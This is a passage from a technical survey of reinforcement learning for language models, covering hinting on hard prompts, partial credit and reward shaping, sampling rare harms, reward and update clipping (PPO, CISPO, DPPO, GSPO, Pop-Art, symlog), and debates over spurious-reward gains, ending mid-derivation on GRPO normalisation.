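A value near zero means that the policy could have written the same answer unaided. Let $p_h$ and $p$ be the pass rates with and without the hint, and let $\bar\rho$ be the average reliance of correct hinted answers. Adding up the unhinted probabilities of all correct answers gives

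$$p = p_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\rho(y)}\big] \ge p_h\,e^{-\bar\rho},$$

where the average runs over correct answers sampled with the hint. The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. If the hinted pass rate is 0.5 and the average reliance is 2, the unhinted pass rate is at least 0.068.

The bound describes the current policy and doesn't predict how much it will learn from an update. It also requires reliance to be high on a very hard prompt. If a hint raises the pass rate from one in 10,000 to one half, the average reliance must be at least $\log 5{,}000 \approx 8.5$. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the answer, so the bound doesn't apply directly to their score.

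A second model learns to write hints and is rewarded for those that produce mixed groups with low reliance on the hint. For a problem about a moving line segment, its hint was to use a parameter and then eliminate it. A version whose reward ignored reliance wrote out the coordinates and listed the equations to set up. The more general hint gave a lower pass rate, 0.13 compared with 0.38, but left more of the solution to the policy. Including reliance in the reward raised the final average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.7 to 44.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.7 to 24.6 for Llama-3.2-3B.

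The policy can write its own hints. Liao and colleagues had it write a short plan from the reference solution, and added the plan to the prompt only when every answer in a group had failed. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this lowered the share of training prompts that never got a correct answer by about 10 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B, but only by about 2 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Even the name of a technique can help. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) added cues such as "Pythagorean theorem" to about half of the attempts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the cues without having to solve the problem, and nobody checked them.

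| Source | Hint | Model | Average score, GRPO | Average score, hints | Cost relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Plan written by the policy | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 42.3 | 2.3× training time |
| Xia and colleagues | Hint from a trained model | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 44.2 | 2.6× time per step |
| Xia and colleagues | Hint from a trained model | Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9 | 24.6 | 3.8× time per step |
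| Lee and colleagues | Name of a technique | Qwen3-4B | 45.4 | 48.9 | 1.4× training compute |

The first three rows use the same six benchmarks, and the last uses a different set of five. All four comparisons give GRPO eight answers per prompt, so part of the gain could come from the hinting methods' extra computation. Lee and colleagues checked this by giving GRPO more answers. With 32, it scored 48.7, about the same as their method with eight, but needed 2.9 times as much training compute. With 64, its score fell to 45.1. The advantage of the other hinting methods is harder to judge because they lack such a comparison.

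The two papers compute the update differently. Liao and colleagues found that keeping the hint in the prompt during the update gave a score of 59.2 with Qwen3-4B, while removing it gave 56.5. Lee and colleagues keep the cue for the main update but add a second term that trains the policy to give the same good answers without it. This second term may be safer with their short cues than with detailed plans, because a short cue changes the answer's probability less, but neither paper tests this.

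### Revising failed answers

Another way to change what the policy samples is to start from its failed answers. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes the first 80% of a failed answer and adjusts the vectors that represent its words to make the known correct answer more likely and the original ending less likely. The model then writes a new ending, and the method keeps the result if the final answer is correct.

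Adding these revised answers to GRPO on prompts that Qwen3-8B-Base had failed 32 times raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 19.4% to 22.6%. The method needs only the final answer, not a written solution. But the adjustments use that answer, so a revised attempt could pass the check without sound reasoning. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the vectors close to those of real words.

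### Exploration bonuses and partial credit

Developers can also add rewards that are easier to get than the rare one. An exploration bonus, for example, rewards the agent for trying something new. One common form adds $c/\sqrt{N(s)}$ to the reward when the agent reaches a situation $s$ that it has visited $N(s)$ times before, so the bonus shrinks with each visit. According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), such bonuses help in games like Montezuma's Revenge.

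A language model can produce new text much more easily than a game-playing agent can reach a new room, and most new text is useless. The usual exploration bonus for language models rewards entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. When Qu and colleagues added this bonus to training on their hard problems, entropy rose out of control and the model solved no more problems than before.

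Another method rewards the policy for solving a problem at least once in $k$ tries. The probability of doing so is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the pass rate, and its gradient is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times the gradient of $p$. This can magnify the signal from a rare success up to $k$ times, but it doesn't help if every sample fails. In one set of experiments, larger values of $k$ gave worse results.

Partial credit can help when a task has steps that a program can check. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs for a robot-sorting puzzle in a language they had invented. Before training, the model solved none of the test problems in 128 tries. Rewarding only programs that passed every test did not improve the model, because no program passed them all. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about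 100 training steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

Sun and colleagues then used partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test, and then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The policy was probably receiving some signal during those 450 steps, because each step sampled 768 programs and even a 0.1% pass rate would have produced about 350 successes in total.

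The switch matters because partial credit can favour the wrong behaviour. A program that always passes nine of ten tests gets an average reward of 0.9. One that passes all ten half the time and none otherwise gets only 0.5, even though only it ever solves the problem. The same thing happened to a game-playing agent in *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023), which learned to collect small, easily found rewards and missed a harder strategy with a larger reward. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) also found that making rewards more frequent can lower an agent's success rate.

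Rewards given at each step can be as sparse as the final reward. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two methods that score each reasoning step by how much it raises the chance of finishing correctly. If no attempt finishes correctly, the estimated chance is zero before and after every step, so every step scores zero. When they used a stronger model to estimate the chance, about half of the steps received a non-zero score, but the policy still never solved the puzzle and often fell into repeating characters. They wrote their own versions of some methods and tested only one small model, so the failures may not generalize.

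### Bonuses that keep the best policy

An agent can get more reward from a badly designed bonus than from reaching the goal. Suppose an agent starts at A, a checkpoint B is one step away, and the goal is one step beyond B. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. To encourage progress, the designer adds a reward of 1 for each arrival at B. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma = 0.99$. Going straight to the goal is worth $1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$. Walking back and forth between A and B forever is worth $1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = 50.3$, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

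Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising it is, and pays a bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ equal to

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

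The potential of every situation between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. No policy can change where it starts, so the bonus does not change how policies rank.

In the example, suppose B has a potential of 1, and A and the goal each have a potential of 0. Moving from A to B then gives a bonus of 0.99, and moving back gives a bonus of $-1$. After discounting, the bonuses for a round trip sum to $0.99 - 0.99 = 0$. Going straight to the goal has a return of 9.9, the same as without any bonus.

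This guarantee has a drawback for language models. With no discounting, the bonuses add the same constant to the reward for every answer to a prompt, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group average. Potential-based bonuses can therefore help only if the algorithm credits individual steps, as methods with process rewards do.

Hindsight relabelling changes the goal of an attempt but keeps the reward rule. Prakash and Buvanesh trace it to *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017). If a robot pushes a block to the wrong place, the method stores the attempt as a success at reaching that place. In the network puzzle, a valid path to the wrong endpoint would become a correct answer for that endpoint. The method works best when any outcome could have been the goal. This is rarely true of a mathematics problem, because a wrong proof seldom proves something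 else of interest.

### Sampling rare harms more often

The simplest way to learn from a rare harm is to train on more of the prompts that cause it. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 1,000 sometimes elicits a dangerous answer, a training step contains 0.8 such answers on average. If developers raise the share of those prompts to 10%, the average rises to 80.

This changes the average that training is trying to improve. Importance sampling corrects for the change by weighting each sample. If a sampler $\mu$ produces answers in place of the policy $\pi$, then for any quantity $f$,

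$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)f(y)\big], \qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

The estimate is unbiased as long as the sampler can produce every answer that contributes to the average.

Suppose the policy gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the sampler does so half the time without changing the relative frequencies of the harmful answers. Each harmful answer gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ and each harmless answer counts as 0, so the average is $0.5 \times 0.0002 = 0.0001$, the true rate. A single weighted sample has a standard deviation of 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary sample, so 100 weighted samples are as precise as a million ordinary ones.

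In a less ideal case, the policy gives two kinds of harmful answer, the first with probability 0.00009 and the second with probability 0.00001. The sampler gives the first kind only once in 1,000 samples and the second kind half the time, so the weights are 0.09 and 0.00002. The estimate is still right on average, but in about 90% of batches of 100 samples, the first kind never appears and the estimate comes out near 0.00001, a tenth of the true rate. In most of the other batches, it is about nine times the true rate.

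Weighting also reduces only the noise in the gradient, not its expected value, which is tiny because the harm hardly affects the average reward. To train more strongly against the harm, developers have to raise the penalty or leave the samples overweighted, which can make the policy too cautious on harmless prompts.

### Finding and measuring rare harms

Oversampling works only for harms that developers already know how to elicit. To find others, they can ask people to attack the model or train another model to do so, with a reward for each harmful answer. This search also has a sparse reward and can keep finding the same weakness. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* trains a second model to produce low-scoring answers that the policy might give, then makes those answers less likely under the policy.

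The number of failures a search finds is weak evidence of how often they occur in normal use. But a language model can compute the exact probability of any text. Adding up the probabilities of all the known harmful answers to a prompt gives a minimum for the harm rate on that prompt, even if none of them appears in an ordinary sample. The true rate can be much higher, because the sum leaves out the many other ways to word a dangerous instruction.

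Developers can also estimate the rate of a rare harm by dividing it into stages. Suppose that 1% of answers recommend a drug without a warning, and that 1% of those also give a dangerous dose. Developers can estimate the first rate from 2,000 answers, and the second from 2,000 continuations of answers that reached the first stage. Each stage gives about 20 examples, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one in 10,000, with an error of roughly 30%. Sampling 4,000 complete answers would give only 0.4 examples of the harm on average. The method misses harmful answers that skip the first stage, such as a dangerous dose that comes with a warning.

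### New abilities or greater reliability

Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning is in reliability. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with ordinary GRPO on their full dataset, its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 18.2% to 32.8%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 tries barely changed, going from 64.4% to 64.0%. The model had become better at solving problems on the first try that it could already solve in several tries. Sun and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues (2025) in which models without reinforcement learning matched or beat models trained with it when both had many attempts.

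Methods aimed at rare successes can also raise the success rate over many attempts. Adding revised answers to the same training brought the 32-try figure to 71.3%. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, the share of HMMT 2025 problems solved within 16 tries was 53.0% before training, 63.8% after ordinary training on hard problems and 67.5% with hints. Such gains don't prove that the model learned anything new, because greater reliability also raises these figures. If a problem's pass rate rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries rises from 28% to 81%.

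The robot-sorting puzzle is stronger evidence for new abilities. Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, which implies an average pass rate below about one in 4,000. After training, it solved nearly all of them. An ability that almost never appears is of no use, so in practice the model learned to do something it could not do before. One could still call this an increase in reliability, since a language model gives every possible program some probability.

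It is less clear how far such learning extends. Sun and colleagues also trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. These models could handle harder versions of the task and combine skills they had learned separately, but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

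## Clipping rewards and clipping updates

Papers on reinforcement learning use the word "clipping" for two different operations. Reward clipping cuts rewards off at fixed limits, which hides how large the clipped rewards were. Update clipping limits how far training can change a token's probability, which mainly slows increases in the probability of tokens that start out improbable.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

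DeepMind used the same settings for its deep Q-network on every Atari game, although the size of scores varies widely between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. DeepMind therefore clipped every reward to the range −1 to 1.

Suppose one strategy earns ten rewards of 1 and another earns a single reward of 100. The second earns ten times as much, but after clipping the totals are 10 and 1, so the agent learns the first. When nearly all rewards are at least 1 in size, as in most Atari games, an agent with clipped rewards maximises how often it gets a reward rather than the total reward.

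van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, showed why DeepMind needed some such measure. Across 57 games, the typical size of the gradient varied by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and by almost four with it. Without clipping, any single learning rate would be far too small for some games and far too large for others.

### Rescaling the predictions instead

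As an alternative, van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art, which rescales the network's prediction targets and leaves the rewards unchanged. A deep Q-network predicts the total future reward of each action. It learns from a target $Y$, the reward it has just received plus its own prediction of the reward that will follow. Pop-Art keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these targets and trains the network to output $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$.

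Each change to $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would by itself change all of the network's predictions, including those that were already right. The prediction is $\sigma(Wh+b)+\mu$, where $h$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer and $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the last one. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer at the same moment:

$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

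For example, suppose $\mu$ is 0, $\sigma$ is 1 and the network outputs 2, so the prediction is 2. A large reward then moves $\mu$ to 10 and $\sigma$ to 4. The adjusted layer outputs −2, and the prediction is $4 \times (-2) + 10 = 2$, as before.

The running averages also limit the effect of a rare, very large reward. If each new target has a weight of $\beta$ in the averages, no normalised target can be larger than $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$, which is about 100 for $\beta = 0.0001$. In one test, a network learned to convert binary numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth example was the number 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent needed such a low learning rate to stay stable on the large example that it learned almost nothing from the others. Rescaling without adjusting the last layer learned faster but made large errors after each large example. Pop-Art did much better than either method.

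Pop-Art narrowed the range of gradient sizes to less than two orders of magnitude and scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score was close to zero, but the agents behaved considerably differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

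In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent, which learned from unclipped rewards, rushed to shoot a mothership worth many points. The agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Both agents ignored rewards more than about a dozen seconds away, so learning from the true rewards did not guarantee a better strategy.

### Logarithmic compression

A logarithm reduces large rewards without making them all equal. The symlog function does this for positive and negative numbers:

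$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

It hardly changes numbers near zero, but it reduces 100 to 4.6 and reduces 89 million, the top score in the game Video Pinball, to 18.3. Its effect on an agent's goals depends on where the designer applies it.

| | Ten rewards of 1 | One reward of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True total | 10 | 100 |
| Each reward clipped at 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Symlog of each reward, then added | 6.9 | 4.6 |
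| Symlog of the total | 2.4 | 4.6 |

Compressing each reward still ranks the two strategies in the wrong order, but compressing the total preserves the correct order. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) compressed totals in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*. They trained PPO's value function to predict the symlog of the total future reward and converted its output back with the inverse function, so the rewards themselves stayed the same.

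Symlog greatly improved PPO's scores on Atari when rewards were not clipped. Combined with several other techniques from DreamerV3, the agent that introduced this use of symlog, it recovered most of the performance that PPO loses without clipping. When rewards were clipped, symlog alone made PPO slightly worse. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that reward clipping is hard to beat on these games, even though it changes the objective.

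Symlog predictions also underestimate the value of rare, large rewards. Suppose a situation yields a reward of 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, so its average value is 1. The average symlog of the reward is 0.046, which converts back to a prediction of only 0.047. PPO uses these predictions mainly as a baseline, so the error does less harm than it would in an agent that used them to choose actions.

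### Caps in preference training

Some RLHF software clips the scores from the reward model. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, for example, clips each score to between −5 and 5 before adding the KL penalty. Clipping stops one extreme score from dominating an update. It also removes the incentive to push scores higher, into a range where the reward model was trained on few comparisons and reward hacking is likely.

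However, a cap erases real differences between answers. If two answers score 6 and 9, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer the second 95% of the time, but with a cap of 5, both get the same reward. If every answer in a group scores above 5, the group provides no learning signal, even though the reward model ranked them.

The lower limit may matter more for safety. With a limit of −5, a rude answer that scores −6 and a dangerous one that scores −12 both become −5, so a harsher penalty for rare harms has no effect beyond that limit.

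The right place for a cap also depends on the reward model. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so developers need to centre them before choosing a cap. Symlog would avoid ties, since it turns 6 and 9 into 1.9 and 2.3, but it would still shrink the gap from 3 to about 0.4.

### How PPO limits an update

Update clipping acts later, when training changes the weights. PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability under the policy that generated the batch:

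$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's advantage, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that token, and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. If the advantage is positive and the ratio rises above 1.2, the minimum becomes the constant $1.2A_t$. Its gradient is zero, so the token's probability isn't pushed any higher. If the advantage is negative, the probability isn't pushed any lower once the ratio falls below 0.8. PPO never clips the gradient when it would move the probability back towards its old value.

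At the first update on a new batch, the policy is still the one that generated the answers, so every ratio is 1, apart from small numerical differences between the generation and training software. Clipping therefore has almost no effect on this update. It matters only when training makes more than one update on the same batch.

The limit allows common tokens to gain much more probability than rare ones. Within one batch, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, whereas a token at 0.0001 can rise only to 0.00012. A token above 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. If a rare token rises exactly to the limit in every batch, it takes 26 batches to get from 0.0001 to 0.01. (A single large step can overshoot the limit, since clipping only removes the push once the token is past it.)

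Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although the probability has changed by only about 0.01. A drop from 0.99 to 0.80 is about 19 times as large, but PPO does not clip it because the ratio is 0.81.

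### Rare words that start a second look

In early experiments for its M1 model, MiniMax found that GRPO failed to produce long chains of reasoning, and traced the problem to update clipping. Words such as "Wait", "However" and "Recheck", which often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning, had low probabilities in the base model. Their ratios rose quickly, so clipping removed them after the first update on each batch, and they contributed almost nothing to the rest of the 16 rounds of updates.

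*DAPO* had already widened the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 while keeping the lower one at 0.8. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, *DAPO* found that some groups of answers became nearly identical early in training and attributed this to the upper limit holding back unlikely tokens. The change is modest, since a token whose probability rises to the limit each time still takes 19 batches to get from 0.0001 to 0.01. MiniMax found the wider limit less effective with 16 rounds of updates.

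MiniMax's own method, CISPO, caps the weight on a token's gradient instead of removing the gradient. Each token contributes

$$\min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\; A_t\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A token whose ratio has reached 100 therefore still contributes to the update, with the same weight as one whose ratio is exactly at the cap. On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched *DAPO*'s accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps.

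### Limiting the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues object that CISPO has no limit on how far the policy can move. Their method, DPPO, keeps a limit but measures the change in probability instead of the ratio. In its simplest form, it blocks an update when the token has already moved in the direction of the push and

$$\big|\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big| > \delta.$$

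With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 would pass and the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 would not.

Qi and colleagues first tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually teach it to solve them all. DPPO came close, while CISPO and a version with no limit collapsed.

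At most 0.5% of updates caused most of the damage. Training in the version with no limit became stable when Qi and colleagues blocked only the updates on below-average answers where a token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5.

They also tested which side of the limit matters for rare tokens. Removing both limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made GRPO learn faster. Removing only the upper limit, which takes *DAPO*'s idea to its extreme, kept the answers varied but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit gave the fastest start, but the policy's answers later became less varied and its reward dropped. Lowering the probability of rare bad tokens therefore seems to matter as much as raising the probability of rare good ones.

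In larger runs with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with the wider upper limit and reached higher scores on AIME 2024 and 2025. It also raised the reward faster in two tests that used a reward model instead of an automatic check.

CISPO collapsed in at least one of the larger runs, but MiniMax completed a three-week run with it on a 456-billion-parameter model. Other parts of the training system may explain the different outcomes. Qi and colleagues link the collapses to a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed by the generation software and the training software, and MiniMax had found and fixed a similar mismatch in its own system.

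### More clipping, faster training

GSPO, a method that Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2025, trains more efficiently than GRPO even though it clips about a hundred times more tokens. It is a counterexample to the pattern that the earlier results suggest, in which training improves when clipping removes fewer tokens.

GSPO computes one ratio for a whole answer, the geometric average of the token ratios:

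$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Averaging over hundreds of tokens keeps this number very close to 1, so GSPO sets its limits very close to 1 too. When an answer crosses a limit, GSPO drops all of its tokens from the update. The Qwen team takes the result as a sign that GRPO's token-by-token ratios are mostly noise.

GSPO is consistent with MiniMax's finding about rare words. PPO-style clipping keeps an answer in the update but drops the words whose probabilities changed most relative to their old values, and these are often the rare ones. GSPO clips or keeps whole answers, so it never drops a rare word while keeping the rest of its answer. The share of clipped tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much useful signal is lost to clipping.

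### Training on random rewards

If clipping treats common and rare tokens differently, it might change a policy even when the rewards contain no information. Suppose a check randomly passes 10% of incorrect answers and fails 20% of correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) explains that the average signal is then $1 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.7$ times its full size. In one experiment it reviews, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions left a fifth of the signal. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, no signal remained and the model learned nothing.

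Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Spurious Rewards* with the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it with GRPO and randomly gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1.

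The gains depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with such rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models, rewards other than the correct ones changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues found that much of the improvement came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Without any training, making the model start its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

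### The explanation by clipping bias

According to Shao and colleagues, random rewards strengthen a habit because of update clipping. Without clipping, random pushes up and down cancel on average. The upper limit removes some of the pushes up, and the lower limit removes some of the pushes down. But a token with a probability above 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, so clipping removes only pushes down and leaves a slight push up. Training then makes the policy do more of what it already does, which helps if its habits are good.

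To test this, Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in the code in one run, and in two others they removed it by changing the batch sizes so that each batch gave only one update. None of these runs reproduced the increase in code and accuracy over 650 steps. However, runs without clipping were unstable, and some with different random seeds did improve.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same kind of random reward. RLOO and REBEL, which don't clip updates, left accuracy unchanged. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. The team also used GRPO, without a language model, to train a policy on two equally good actions, and the policy drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start.

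This supports a bias towards the model's existing behavior, but not the claim that random rewards reliably help. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which RLOO does not, but this cannot explain the drift because a random reward's advantage averages zero either way.

### Memorised problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the gains come from memory. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. It completed none of the newer problems in LiveMathBench.

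Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. This is strong evidence that random rewards don't improve reasoning in general. It is weaker evidence that memorisation is the whole explanation, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways and may give the model fewer useful behaviours to strengthen.

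The test format may also explain some of the apparent gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the question came in the official chat format, and that training mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the accuracy it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several papers of this kind, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a well-chosen prompt.

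Memory and clipping bias can both be part of the explanation. Through clipping bias, random rewards could move a model towards its existing habits, which could include recalling solutions from its training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches a model for the layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper sets out to show.

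### Improvement without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping made the policy's answers more uniform, as measured by entropy, and switching it off made them more varied. Since accuracy could improve in both cases, a more uniform policy cannot fully explain the gains.

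They also calculated that the average size of the ordinary update was at least 17 times that of the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiments, because with random rewards the ordinary updates point in random directions and mostly cancel out. If each random step is 17 times as long as a small step that always goes the same way, the small steps add up to about the same net distance as the random ones after about 300 steps. The calculation therefore can't rule out a bias that builds up slowly.

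Chen and colleagues report gains on models outside the Qwen-Math family as evidence against the memory explanation. Without clipping, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping. But they note that its base model and DeepSeek-R1 both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out memory. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have been trained on the problems, gained less.

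Chen and colleagues suggest that the strength of the model matters most. If $n$ answers in a group of $G$ are correct, random rewards give those answers less total advantage than accurate rewards would, by $n(G-n)/G$ on average. For 16 answers, this loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so it is smaller for a strong model.

But that loss is the entire advantage the correct answers would have received, so random rewards give the model nothing to learn from on average. The formula can explain why strong models stay stable under random rewards, but not why they improve. *Mirage or Method?* also finds that such effects depend on how well the model can already do the task, measured by whether it succeeds at least once in several tries.

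The dispute is still open. In the first version of their paper, in June 2025, Shao and colleagues offered clipping bias as a hypothesis, left the exact mechanism to future work, and warned against testing only on Qwen models. In their February 2026 revision, they made clipping bias the main explanation and added that large gains on Qwen models can appear without any real improvement in ability. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still listed clipping, memorised problems and model strength as competing explanations, because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

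Under all three explanations, a higher score after training on a weak or noisy reward does not show that the reward contained useful information. Gupta and Joshi recommend repeating the run with random rewards, using more than one model family, and testing on problems written after the models' training data ends.

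## Dividing rewards by their spread

A teacher can mark the same exam out of 10 or out of 1,000 without changing the quality of the answers. If the marks were rewards, plain gradient descent would make updates 100 times as large on the second scale. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards removes this effect. It also keeps a steadier balance between the reward and fixed-weight terms, such as a KL penalty.

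PPO software usually divides advantages by their standard deviation across a whole batch. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on five simulated robots. They tried 625 combinations of four settings on several versions of PPO, in more than 4.3 million runs. The division raised PPO's score when they tuned the settings for each robot separately. But it also widened the gap between that score and the one PPO reached with the best single combination for all five robots. This contradicts the common view that the division makes PPO easier to tune.

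### A separate divisor for each group

A divisor shared by the whole batch rescales every advantage equally, so it changes the length of the reward's gradient but not its direction. GRPO instead uses the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Each prompt now has its own multiplier, so the division changes how much the prompts count relative to one another.

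Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Two answers to another prompt score 0.501 and 0.499. Their standard deviation is only 0.001, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Any two unequal scores in a group of two give this result. Software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 would only reduce the second pair of advantages to ±0.91.

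Dividing by the spread is useful if the difference of 0.002 reflects a real preference with a shrunken score, as in Razin and colleagues' perfectly accurate reward model, because it restores the preference to full strength. It is a fault if the 0.002 is only noise in the reward model, because it gives that noise the same strength as a real preference. It is impossible to tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

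### The size of an update for right-or-wrong rewards

When every reward is either 1 or 0, such tiny gaps cannot occur. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is either zero, in which case every advantage is also zero, or at least 0.33. The division therefore never multiplies an advantage by more than about 3. In a group of 64, the limit is about 8.

Bay and Yearick derive exactly what the division does in this case. Suppose $k$ of $G$ answers are correct. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is

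$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Each correct answer has an advantage of $\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}$, and each incorrect one has $-\frac{k}{G\sigma}$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the correct answers and $\bar s_-$ the average over the incorrect ones. GRPO multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage and averages the results over all $G$ answers. The correct answers together contribute $\bar s_+$ times a factor of

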